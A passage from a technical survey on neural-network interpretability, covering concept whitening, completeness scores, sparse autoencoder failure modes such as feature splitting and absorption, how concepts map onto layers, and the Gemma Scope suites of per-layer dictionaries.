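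Someone also has to label the examples. Chen and colleagues took examples of properties such as "cold", "damp" and "metal" from a database of scene attributes, keeping only the images on which all three annotators agreed. This produces clean examples, but it requires three judgements per image and discards the borderline cases that would show where a concept ends.

Existing labels are also a biased sample of possible concepts. Annotators tend to label what a particular task needs, usually objects, and to ignore properties such as lighting or furniture style. *Network Dissection* (2017) has a broader vocabulary because it combines several labelled collections, but it is still limited to concepts that somebody has labelled.

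Even a well-labelled set of examples may not define the intended concept. Chen and colleagues found that when the main dataset lacked images of a concept, that concept's axis could respond to things that resembled it. The "bench" axis responded to slats and wood textures, and the "umbrella" axis responded to tents.

Continuous properties cause a different problem, because current methods define a concept by a set of examples or treat it as a yes-or-no variable. A size concept with a cutoff at 10 mm puts lesions of 9.9 mm and 10.1 mm in opposite classes, and lesions of 10.1 mm and 40 mm in the same class. More cutoffs preserve more information, but the resulting concepts overlap heavily. If nine cutoffs divide the lesions into ten groups with equal numbers of lesions, the concepts "above the fifth cutoff" and "above the sixth" have a correlation of about 0.8. This is awkward for methods such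 as concept whitening, which requires uncorrelated axes.

### The missing concept in the skin-lesion data

The skin-lesion experiment shows what can go wrong when the available labels determine the list of concepts. Chen and colleagues used 9,058 images from ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion images. They chose the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" because the archive recorded age and size, and they took the 10 mm cutoff from clinical practice. As described earlier, they had assigned no concept to the most important axis.

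To find out what that axis responded to, they took the ten images that activated it most, covered small patches of each image one at a time, and recorded which patches reduced the activation most when hidden. These patches lay along the lesion's border more consistently than the corresponding patches for six other axes. An irregular border is a well-known warning sign of melanoma, and doctors consider it more important than size.

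The archive had no labels for irregular borders, so Chen and colleagues could not test this interpretation. The interpretation rests on visually inspecting ten images, and whitening does not guarantee that an unassigned axis matches a single concept. Rudin and colleagues wrote that the dataset's attributes "might be missing the key concept". As a remedy, they proposed active learning, in which an algorithm helps domain experts create and refine concepts during training. A doctor could label borders once an important axis appeared to respond to them.

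### A score for completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a list of concepts is sufficient for a task. Each concept is a direction in one layer of a trained network. For an input $x$, the concept scores $v_c(x)$ measure how closely the layer's activations match each direction, and any match below a threshold counts as zero. A small auxiliary network $g$ converts these scores back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original network, $h$, turn the activations into a prediction. The completeness score is

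$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $f$ is the whole original network, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ means $g$ is the best converter available. A score of 1 means predictions from the concept scores are as accurate as the network's own, and 0 means they are no more accurate than random guessing.

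Take 100 photographs, of which half show bedrooms, and a network that classifies 90 of them correctly. Beds appear in 40 photographs, and 36 of these are bedrooms. Of the 60 photographs without a bed, 14 are bedrooms. Answering "bedroom" whenever there is a bed gives the right answer for $36 + 46 = 82$ photographs, so the concept "bed" has a completeness score of

$$\frac{0.82 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.8$$

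Suppose we add the concept "nightstand", and nightstands appear in 10 of the photographs without beds, and 9 of those 10 are bedrooms. Answering "bedroom" whenever either concept is present is right for $36 + 9 + 45 = 90$ photographs, which raises the score to 1.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users who get a low score could label more concepts. But a low score doesn't show that the concepts already listed are irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues give an example with $m$ independent concepts, each present half the time, and a network that outputs "yes" when an odd number are present. All $m$ concepts together score 1, but any $m-1$ of them score 0, because the missing concept can always reverse the output.

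*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that makes the same point for a single concept. If the concept $c$ and the network's answer $h$ are both coded as $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no", the best possible accuracy in recovering the answer from the concept is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell=\pm1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x)=\ell]\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x)=\ell)$$

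In the odd-number example, "yes" and "no" are equally common whether or not any one concept is present, so both averages are zero and the accuracy is one half.

Yeh and colleagues also developed a method that searches for concept directions with a high completeness score. They applied it to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Assuming random guessing is right half the time, this means the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of about 89%. Two of the concepts matched negative phrases, and a third matched strong praise, with frequent words such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The fourth is harder to name because its most frequent words included "movies", "like", "see" and "love".

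They then took text fragments that matched each concept and added them to the ends of reviews. The network's average score for a positive review fell from 0.516 to 0.103 when they added fragments for one of the negative concepts, and rose to 0.678 when they added fragments for the strong-praise concept. This is better evidence than the completeness score that the network responds to these properties, although each fragment may contain more than the concept it was chosen to represent.

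A high score can mislead in several ways. The converter $g$ can translate information about beds into whatever activations the later layers respond to, even if the network itself never uses the concept of a bed. The concept scores are continuous, so they can leak information beyond the concept, as in bottleneck models. With a low enough threshold, 512 random directions in a 512-dimensional layer would preserve all the information in its activations and score 1, even though the directions may not correspond to any concept. Rare features barely affect the result, because a feature that matters for one input in a thousand can change the accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The score measures whether the concepts are sufficient for a task, and a sufficient list may still omit much of what the network uses.

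### Why learned lists need assumptions

Since people struggle to write the list, an algorithm might learn it from data. The impossibility result mentioned earlier limits this approach, and two factors are enough to show why. Suppose that pictures of faces depend on age $a$ and pose $b$, which are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution with mean zero. Define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

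The new factors $u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same distribution as $a$ and $b$. A program that samples $u$ and $v$, converts them back into age and pose, and renders the face produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing $u$ alone changes both age and pose. No method can identify the right pair of factors from the pictures alone.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. A method can therefore succeed only if its assumptions about the factors happen to fit the data. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it leaves open whether real images have enough structure for reasonable assumptions to work.

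The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method, and with it the assumptions the method rests on, explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its main penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

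Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, which can settle the choice of axes. Suppose that two perpendicular features, with varying strengths, each appear on one input in twenty. If the axes line up with the features, an average of 0.1 coordinates are nonzero per input. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees nearly doubles that average, because either feature then makes both coordinates nonzero. A preference for sparse descriptions therefore selects the axes that line up with the features, but it also introduces errors.

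### Features missing from large dictionaries

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allocates a limited number of latents among features. If every feature is either present or absent, one latent can represent each feature, and the SAE reduces its error most by covering common features first. In that case, an SAE with $N$ latents finds the $N$ most common features and misses the rest.

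An SAE's budget of latents covers fewer features when some of them have several dimensions. For example, Shi and colleagues report that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. Those extra latents could have represented rarer features.

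Their mathematical model assumes that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature had several dimensions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

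Real SAEs may avoid this problem. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as angle, extra latents soon stopped being useful. The researchers don't know the frequencies or shapes of features in real networks, and they leave the question open.

An experiment by Leask and co-workers gives more direct evidence of omissions. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask's group took latents from a larger dictionary that were unlike any in a smaller one for the same layer, and added them to the smaller one. The squared error of its reconstructions fell by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. The experiment doesn't show how much is missing from the larger dictionary.

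### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary may also replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for apostrophes might become several, each for a different context. The split could reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but an SAE can also split features when the data contain no such distinctions.

Makelov and co-workers tested this with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. According to Shi and colleagues, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower combined reconstruction and sparsity loss than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. More data wouldn't change this result, because the comparison doesn't depend on sample size. Makelov and co-workers also examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies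 the recipient in sentences with two names. A single yes-or-no fact about the position of a name was spread over at least ten latents, whose activating inputs had no obvious common meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a latent for a general concept stays silent on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its work. Shi and colleagues present a derivation by Chanin and co-workers that explains why sparsity encourages this. Suppose that feature 1 is "starts with s" and feature 2 is "the word *short*", which can appear only together with feature 1. Their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length one. Consider an SAE with two latents:

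$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)^{\top}x\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2^{\top}x)$$

$$\hat{x} = z_1 w_1 + z_2(w_2 + \delta w_1)$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0$, each latent represents its own feature. At $\delta = 1$, the "starts with s" latent is silent on "short", and the other latent supplies both directions. If $p_{10}$ is the probability that only feature 1 is present and $p_{11}$ the probability that both are, the average sum of the latents is

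$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so within this family of solutions, the sparsity penalty always favours complete absorption.

Chanin and co-workers found an example in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with "s" fairly well but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. Setting this second latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong letters, by more than 6 units. Zeroing any other latent changed it by at most 0.5. In a wider sweep, the average absorption rate reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The researchers measured absorption only on first-letter spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds they set by hand.

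A large dictionary can have gaps in its general concepts, but making it smaller doesn't solve the problem. A dictionary with fewer latents than features tends to merge features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging.

### The unexplained remainder

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild is its residual. For a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Engels and co-workers fitted a formula to dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, the unexplained share is approximately

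$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained, although this extrapolates beyond the measured sizes.

Engels and co-workers used a linear formula to partly predict the residual from the same activations, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary, so the residual is not just random noise. Larger dictionaries also tended to make large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. One possible explanation is that some of the network's information is dense, meaning it varies on nearly every input, and a sparse dictionary represents such information poorly.

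The reported unexplained share can understate the error outside a single dominant direction, as it did for Qwen-2.5-7B. To see how common this is, Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained share outside that direction by the reported total in several public collections of SAEs. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, which covers Gemma 2, so excluding that direction hardly changes the estimates for that model. The ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2.

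They also trained SAEs on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% of the variance to about 22%. The error fell by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so in most models the dominant direction accounts for only a small part of the remainder.

### Different dictionaries from different seeds

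Two SAEs trained on the same activations can produce different lists of concepts. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random seeds shared just 30% of their latents. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if the other SAE's dictionary contains a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7.

Delisle and Tan found that the latents that mattered most to GPT-2 were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. They ranked latents by how much the network's loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Delisle and Tan traced this to the dominant direction, which different runs rebuilt from different combinations of latents.

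Removing that direction before training raised the shared proportion of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The problem also nearly disappeared in SAEs that penalised the sizes of the latents instead of limiting how many could be active. However, removing the direction helped much less across the whole dictionary, where the shared proportion remained between 44% and 68%. The correction makes the most important latents more trustworthy, but about a third or more of the dictionary still depends on the seed.

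Other results are more favourable. Leask and co-workers found matches for 94% of latents in two GPT-2 dictionaries, using the same similarity threshold. Gerasimov and co-workers (2026) found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns and tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional subspaces from run to run. Different seeds may therefore find the same information but divide it up differently.

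### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address the trade-off between large and small dictionaries by training several sizes together, one inside another. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents must rebuild the activations on their own, as must the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

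where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. General concepts tend to go first because they reduce the error on many inputs, and later latents can add detail.

The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with s" latent, its squared error on the word "short" is $1 + \delta^2$, so silencing the latent now increases the error. The sum of this error and the sparsity penalty $\lambda(2-\delta)$ is smallest when $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the latent keeps 95% of its strength on "short", whereas an ordinary SAE would minimise its loss by silencing it completely.

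Each smaller dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is still small, however, so training still favours merging concepts that often occur together. Shi and colleagues also point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, without establishing that the network uses the same one. Matryoshka SAEs may give a better-organised list of concepts, but the list still needs to be checked against the network.

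### Lists proposed by language models

Language models greatly reduce the work of compiling long lists of named concepts. Given the names of the classes, a language model can propose hundreds of properties that might distinguish them. A second model, trained on images and captions, can then score how well each photograph matches each property, so nobody needs to label examples by hand.

But a list that a language model writes from class names reflects what people have written about bedrooms and kitchens. It would probably include "bed" and "cooker" and miss the dark corners that a particular network relies on. Showing the language model some inputs that activate a neuron or latent brings the list closer to what the network responds to, but the language model can still propose only properties that it can put into words. The completeness score could test whether such a list is sufficient for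 the task, but not whether the network uses the proposed concepts.

### Is there a single correct list?

Some researchers question whether any single dictionary is the correct one. Leask and co-workers proposed that a canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit could be broken into smaller ones). The 10% improvement from transplanted latents is evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction, yet it explained 55% of the variance among the directions. They concluded that many latents are combinations of simpler concepts.

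This is evidence against treating individual latents as basic units, but it doesn't show that the network has no definite features. The second SAE decomposed the dictionary's directions without testing whether the network uses their parts separately. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) agrees that many existing methods fail to recover a canonical set of features reliably. It treats recovery as a statistical problem in which the concepts follow an unknown distribution from a known class, so whether a unique answer is possible depends on what one assumes about that class. Some researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations partly in the hope of avoiding feature splitting.

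If subspaces are more reproducible than individual latents, an analyst listing concepts might assign related ones to a shared group of axes, much as Chen and colleagues suggested for correlated concepts. This weaker alternative to the disentanglement constraint would let the analyst say which group carries information about, for example, the position of a name, without claiming that any single axis in the group has a fixed meaning.

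## Which concepts belong in which layer?

Rudin and colleagues ask for a hierarchy of concepts as well as a complete list. They argue that no single list can serve every layer, because deep networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones. Early layers detect colours, textures and parts of objects, and deeper layers combine these into objects or weather. An early layer cannot represent "weather outside" well, so a method that assigned the same concepts to every layer would name some early-layer axes after concepts those layers cannot yet detect.

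### Who could write the hierarchy?

Suppose doctors want a network to detect arthritis in x-rays, and their concepts include "shape of the joint" and "bone spur". Rudin and colleagues class joint shape as low-level and bone spurs as high-level, so the doctors would want joint shape in an earlier layer. The methods available in 2021 could only put both in the same layer.

The order in this example comes from medical knowledge, so it reflects how doctors think about joints. A network might instead detect bone spurs from small bright points along the edge of a bone, without first representing the shape of the joint. The doctors' order would then be wrong for that network.

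Most domains have no ready-made order for their concepts. Rudin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to define the hierarchy by hand when there may be thousands of concepts, and they call automating it a further challenge. With 1,000 concepts, there are 499,500 pairs in which one concept might depend on the other.

### The "airplane" axis at different depths

The best evidence for the argument in image classifiers is the earlier experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved the whitening layer through ResNet18. They kept the concepts the same and collected the ten photographs that most strongly activated each axis. At layer 16, the top photographs on the "airplane" axis showed airplanes. At layer 2, they generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The top layer 2 photographs for beds had warm colours, and those for people had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks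 of light.

The researchers also tracked how individual photographs ranked against all the others on the "airplane" and "bed" axes at each position of the whitening layer. In the lower layers, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed", because blue is typical of airplane photographs and most bedrooms have warm colours. In the deeper layers it ranked high on "bed" and low on "airplane". A photograph of a sunset started high on "bed" and low on "airplane", then fell on "bed" and rose on "airplane" in the deeper layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may use the presence of sky to detect airplanes, in which case even the deep "airplane" axis represents more than airplanes.

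These trajectories are less precise than they look. Each point comes from a separately trained network. Most photographs have activations near zero on both axes, so a small change in activation can move a photograph past many others in the ranking. The properties that the early axes capture also depend on how the researchers reduce a channel's map of responses to a single number. Other methods often gave different-looking properties.

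The results show that an axis labelled with a concept can represent something else. The alignment step rotates the axis towards whatever in the layer best distinguishes the example images, and at layer 2 this is a combination of colours. If someone whitened all 17 layers of ResNet18 with the same list of objects, the early layers would have axes named "airplane" and "bed" that respond to blue and orange. An analyst who trusted the names would wrongly conclude that the network recognises airplanes in its early layers.

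Chen and colleagues see the mismatched axes as useful because they point to simpler concepts that people could define and use in the early layers. They leave automatic detection of these concepts to future work. Such a procedure would derive the concepts from what each layer represents, so it would not need an expert to guess the order.

### A tree inside one layer

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, extended concept whitening to concepts that form a tree. They used 9,173 photographs of agricultural objects, with 21 concepts in all. "Apple", for instance, is the parent of three varieties: Fuji, Melrose and Golden. Their method, HaST-CW, chooses perpendicular axes $q_i$ that maximise

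$$\sum_{i} \Big( q_i^{\top}\bar z_i + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{children of } i} q_c^{\top}\bar z_i \Big)$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average whitened activation of concept $i$'s examples and $N_i$ is the number of its children. The first term is ordinary concept whitening. The second rewards the examples of a parent concept for activating its children's axes as well.

If the average of the apple examples has length one, the objective on those examples alone is largest when the average scores 0.87 on the "apple" axis and 0.29 on each of the three variety axes. The objective therefore spreads information about apples in general across four axes, but the disentanglement constraint requires it to pass through one.

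A further loss keeps siblings, such as two varieties of apple, closer together than cousins, which are concepts whose parents are siblings. If $d$ is the distance between two images in the latent space and $m$ is a chosen margin, each comparison adds

$$\max\{0,\; d(\text{image, sibling}) - d(\text{image, cousin}) + m\}$$

With a margin of 0.5, a sibling at distance 1.0 and a cousin at distance 1.2 add a penalty of 0.3.

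HaST-CW therefore encodes the tree in the geometry of a single latent space rather than across the network's layers. Its tree also records that a Melrose is a kind of apple, whereas Rudin and colleagues need a hierarchy of what a network builds its representation of an apple from, such as colours and textures. Knowing that one category contains another does not determine which of them a network represents first.

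Dai and colleagues compared the same concepts at two depths. With ordinary concept whitening, the five photographs that most activated the "Apple-Melrose" axis at layer 4 all showed weeds. With HaST-CW, the top photographs for the six concepts they examined already matched their concepts at layer 4. A particular mixture of colour and texture may be enough to pick out one class from 21, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that complex concepts need deep layers. The distance loss also trains the network to separate the classes in the tree, so the result may show that training can move a distinction to an earlier layer, but not where an ordinary network would make it.

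The tree had no clear effect on accuracy. A ResNet50 scored 69.25% with ordinary concept whitening and 69.49% with the full version of HaST-CW. The reported spread over five runs was more than three percentage points for each.

### Hierarchies that span layers

A concept bottleneck model with several levels would build the order into the network. In the arthritis example, an early bottleneck would predict joint shape and other simple properties, a later one would predict bone spurs from those properties, and the diagnosis would depend on the later concepts. Each level would need its own labels. A concept missing from the early bottleneck would affect every later level, because those levels could use only what the early bottleneck passes on. Allowing extra information through would protect accuracy but bring back leakage at every level.

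Researchers have worked out part of a hierarchy by hand for InceptionV1, the image network mentioned earlier. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) sorts the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what activates them. Most neurons in the first layer detect either edges at particular angles or contrasts between colours. Neurons in later layers detect lines and curves, and some in the fifth detect object boundaries, eyes and rough head shapes.

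This order fits the premise that networks build complex concepts from simple ones. But some families, including curves, appear in more than one layer, and the taxonomy has a leftover category for neurons that fit no family. It also covers only the part of the network where polysemantic neurons are least common, so sorting deeper layers the same way would probably be harder.

### Features that stay in the residual stream

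Transformers make it harder to say which layer a concept belongs in. Shi and colleagues point out that a direction one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. A concept computed by a single layer can therefore be present at many depths.

Features still follow some order from simple to complex across layers. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Yun and co-workers that found low-level features in shallow layers and high-level patterns in deeper ones. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) gives words that start with certain letters as an example of an early feature, but it also cites a finding that most features in the residual stream change relatively little from layer to layer.

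One way to reconcile order with persistence is to assign a feature to the layer where it first appears. *ReSAE* (2026) attempts this by removing what an earlier layer already predicts. For two selected layers with activations $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$, the method fits a linear prediction of the later layer from the earlier one and keeps the difference:

$$r^{(2)} = h^{(2)} - \big(A\,h^{(1)} + c\big)$$

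An SAE trained on $r^{(2)}$ should then represent only what is new, but what counts as new depends on which layers the analyst selects. If the selected layers are 4, 8 and 12, a feature that arises in layer 5 counts as new at layer 8. The subtraction also removes any feature that is a weighted sum of earlier features. If a network represented "bedroom" as the sum of "bed" and "lamp", ReSAE would remove it, even though a person would place it higher in the hierarchy.

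### One dictionary for every depth

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer to test how many layers features persist through. Each layer's activations were separate training examples, so the same latent could be active at any depth. The researchers expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

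To measure this, they calculated how much of a latent's activation on a given token occurs at each layer. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share is

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of the layer number $L$ measures how widely the latent spreads over the network. If a latent is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 10 on the other half, the variance is 16 over all tokens but zero on any single token. If it is equally active at both layers on every token, the variance is 16 both over all tokens and on each single token.

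In the Pythia family of language models, the latents mostly resembled the first of these examples. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for one latent averaged 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, so single latents appeared at many depths. On a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of the latent's overall variance. The same latent tended to be active at one layer on one input and at a different layer on another.

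A feature that appears in the SAE's latents at only one layer could still remain in the stream at later layers. The stream's activations grow with depth, so a contribution of constant size becomes a smaller part of the total. The SAE rescales the activations and keeps only the 32 largest latents at each layer, so the feature's latent may no longer be among them.

The coordinates of the stream may also shift between layers. Lawson and colleagues checked this with the tuned lens, a method that learns to translate each layer's coordinates into the final layer's. With the translation, latents were active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The 54–88% figure fell to 37–41%, the opposite of what they had expected.

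The dictionary is also imperfect. Replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models, typically lowering the probability of the right token by 33 to 43%. The features it misses might persist across more or fewer layers than the ones it finds.

### Matching features between layers

Other researchers train a separate SAE for each layer and look for latents with similar directions in the next layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that latents change most between the first two layers. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of latents in the first layer had no close match in the second, compared with 16.0% between the second and third layers. Later transitions preserved 60 to 70% of features. In Gemma-2-2B, the share without a match was 82.8% at the first transition,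 51.9% at the second and under 5% in later layers.

According to Cho and colleagues, the early break occurs because the first layer mainly encodes the identity of each token, before attention has brought in much context. They found 91% of GPT-2 Small's single-token features, which are latents that respond to one word and its variants, in the first layer. This is the clearest case in these studies of a type of feature that belongs at one depth. Even so, single-token features persisted more strongly than polysemantic ones, scoring 2.7 times as high on the researchers' standardised measure.

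The test for a match requires a cosine similarity of only 0.3, whereas the comparisons between random seeds described earlier required 0.7. Two directions about 73 degrees apart can therefore count as the same feature. Because the test is so lenient, the high failure rates at the first transition are convincing, but features in later layers could drift a good deal and still match at high rates.

A second measurement suggests that drift does occur in Gemma-2-2B. Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main directions of neighbouring dictionaries, using a score that is 1 when they span the same subspace and 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular. GPT-2 Small scored 0.26 at the first transition and above 0.9 afterwards. Gemma-2-2B started at 0.23 and averaged only 0.51 from the sixth layer on, even though nearly all of its later latents had a match.

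In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used a different test on Gemma 2. They paired the latents in each layer one-to-one with those in the next, choosing the pairing that made the SAE weights as similar as possible overall. Each latent in these SAEs has a threshold that its activation must exceed, and the thresholds grow with depth as the stream's activations do. To account for scale, Balagansky and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by its threshold and divided its encoder weights by the same threshold, which does not change the SAE's output.

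They then asked a language model whether the written descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after the tenth layer. This conflicts with Cho and colleagues' finding that nearly all latents have a match from about the third layer on.

The conflict may come from the methods. Two latents can have directions within 73 degrees of each other and still receive different descriptions. Pairing also matches every latent with another, even if its feature has split into several latents or has no equivalent in the next layer. Balagansky and colleagues mainly suspect the early SAEs, which differ widely in how many latents are active at once. They add that early features may be more polysemantic and so harder to describe. Paired latents in the early layers still tended to be active together to some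 extent, which suggests that the descriptions missed some continuity.

### Stages of inference

A coarser proposal assigns kinds of work, rather than individual concepts, to different depths. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers of language models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept most of their accuracy, which would be surprising if each layer depended on a fixed set of concepts from the layer before it.

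They suggest that inference has four overlapping stages. Early layers combine tokens into larger units such as words and names, and the next layers build features of those units and their context. Later layers turn these features into predictions of the next token, and the last ones sharpen the prediction by suppressing alternatives. Cho and colleagues found a sharp break after the first layer, which fits this account of the early layers. But the stages are too broad to place individual concepts. And because the last stages predict the next token, the deepest features in a language model need not be the most abstract.

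### How far does "one concept, one layer" hold?

In an image network without shortcuts, such as VGG16, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If beds first become detectable in layer 8 and still affect the final label, information about them must pass through every later layer, either separately or merged into something else, such as "bedroom". A hierarchy for such a network would have to give each concept a range of layers, from the first that represents it to the last that carries it. The whitening experiments roughly support where this range starts, since colours are available early and objects only later, but they provide little evidence about where it ends. ResNet18 also has shortcut paths that add a block's input to its output, so a concept can bypass some layers without any of them rebuilding it.

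In transformers, even the lower end is uncertain outside the first layer or two. A feature may stay in the residual stream, drift to a new direction or fade relative to what later layers add. Lawson and colleagues found that the same direction can be active at different depths on different inputs, so an analyst cannot assign it a fixed range of layers without checking how that range varies across inputs.

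## What happens when every layer is decomposed separately?

The most direct way to decompose a whole network is to train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every layer. Each SAE covers whatever its own layer represents, so nobody has to decide in advance which features belong at which depth. Google DeepMind has done this for two families of open language models. A complete set of SAEs still does not explain the whole network, because it does not show how latents in different layers relate or whether the network would still work if it ran on all the reconstructions at once.

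### Gemma Scope

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), and on three of the 46 layers of the larger 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP block. At each of these 204 sites, they trained SAEs of two sizes, one with 16,384 latents and a larger one with 65,536 in the 2B model or 131,072 in the 9B model. A few layers also have SAEs with about a million latents. Counting versions at different levels of sparsity, the release contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

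Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The researchers saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, and estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at the same three sites, with targets of 10 or 100 active latents per token. Four layers in each model have a wider range of dictionaries, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110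 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. Some dictionaries in the release span several layers.

Even so, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in using the suite to trace computations and debug strange model behaviour.

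Each dictionary in these suites has the gaps and unstable latents described earlier for single SAEs, and comparing the quality of different layers is difficult. Delisle and Tan show why with a formula. If a single direction holds a share $w$ of a layer's variance and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1-w}$$

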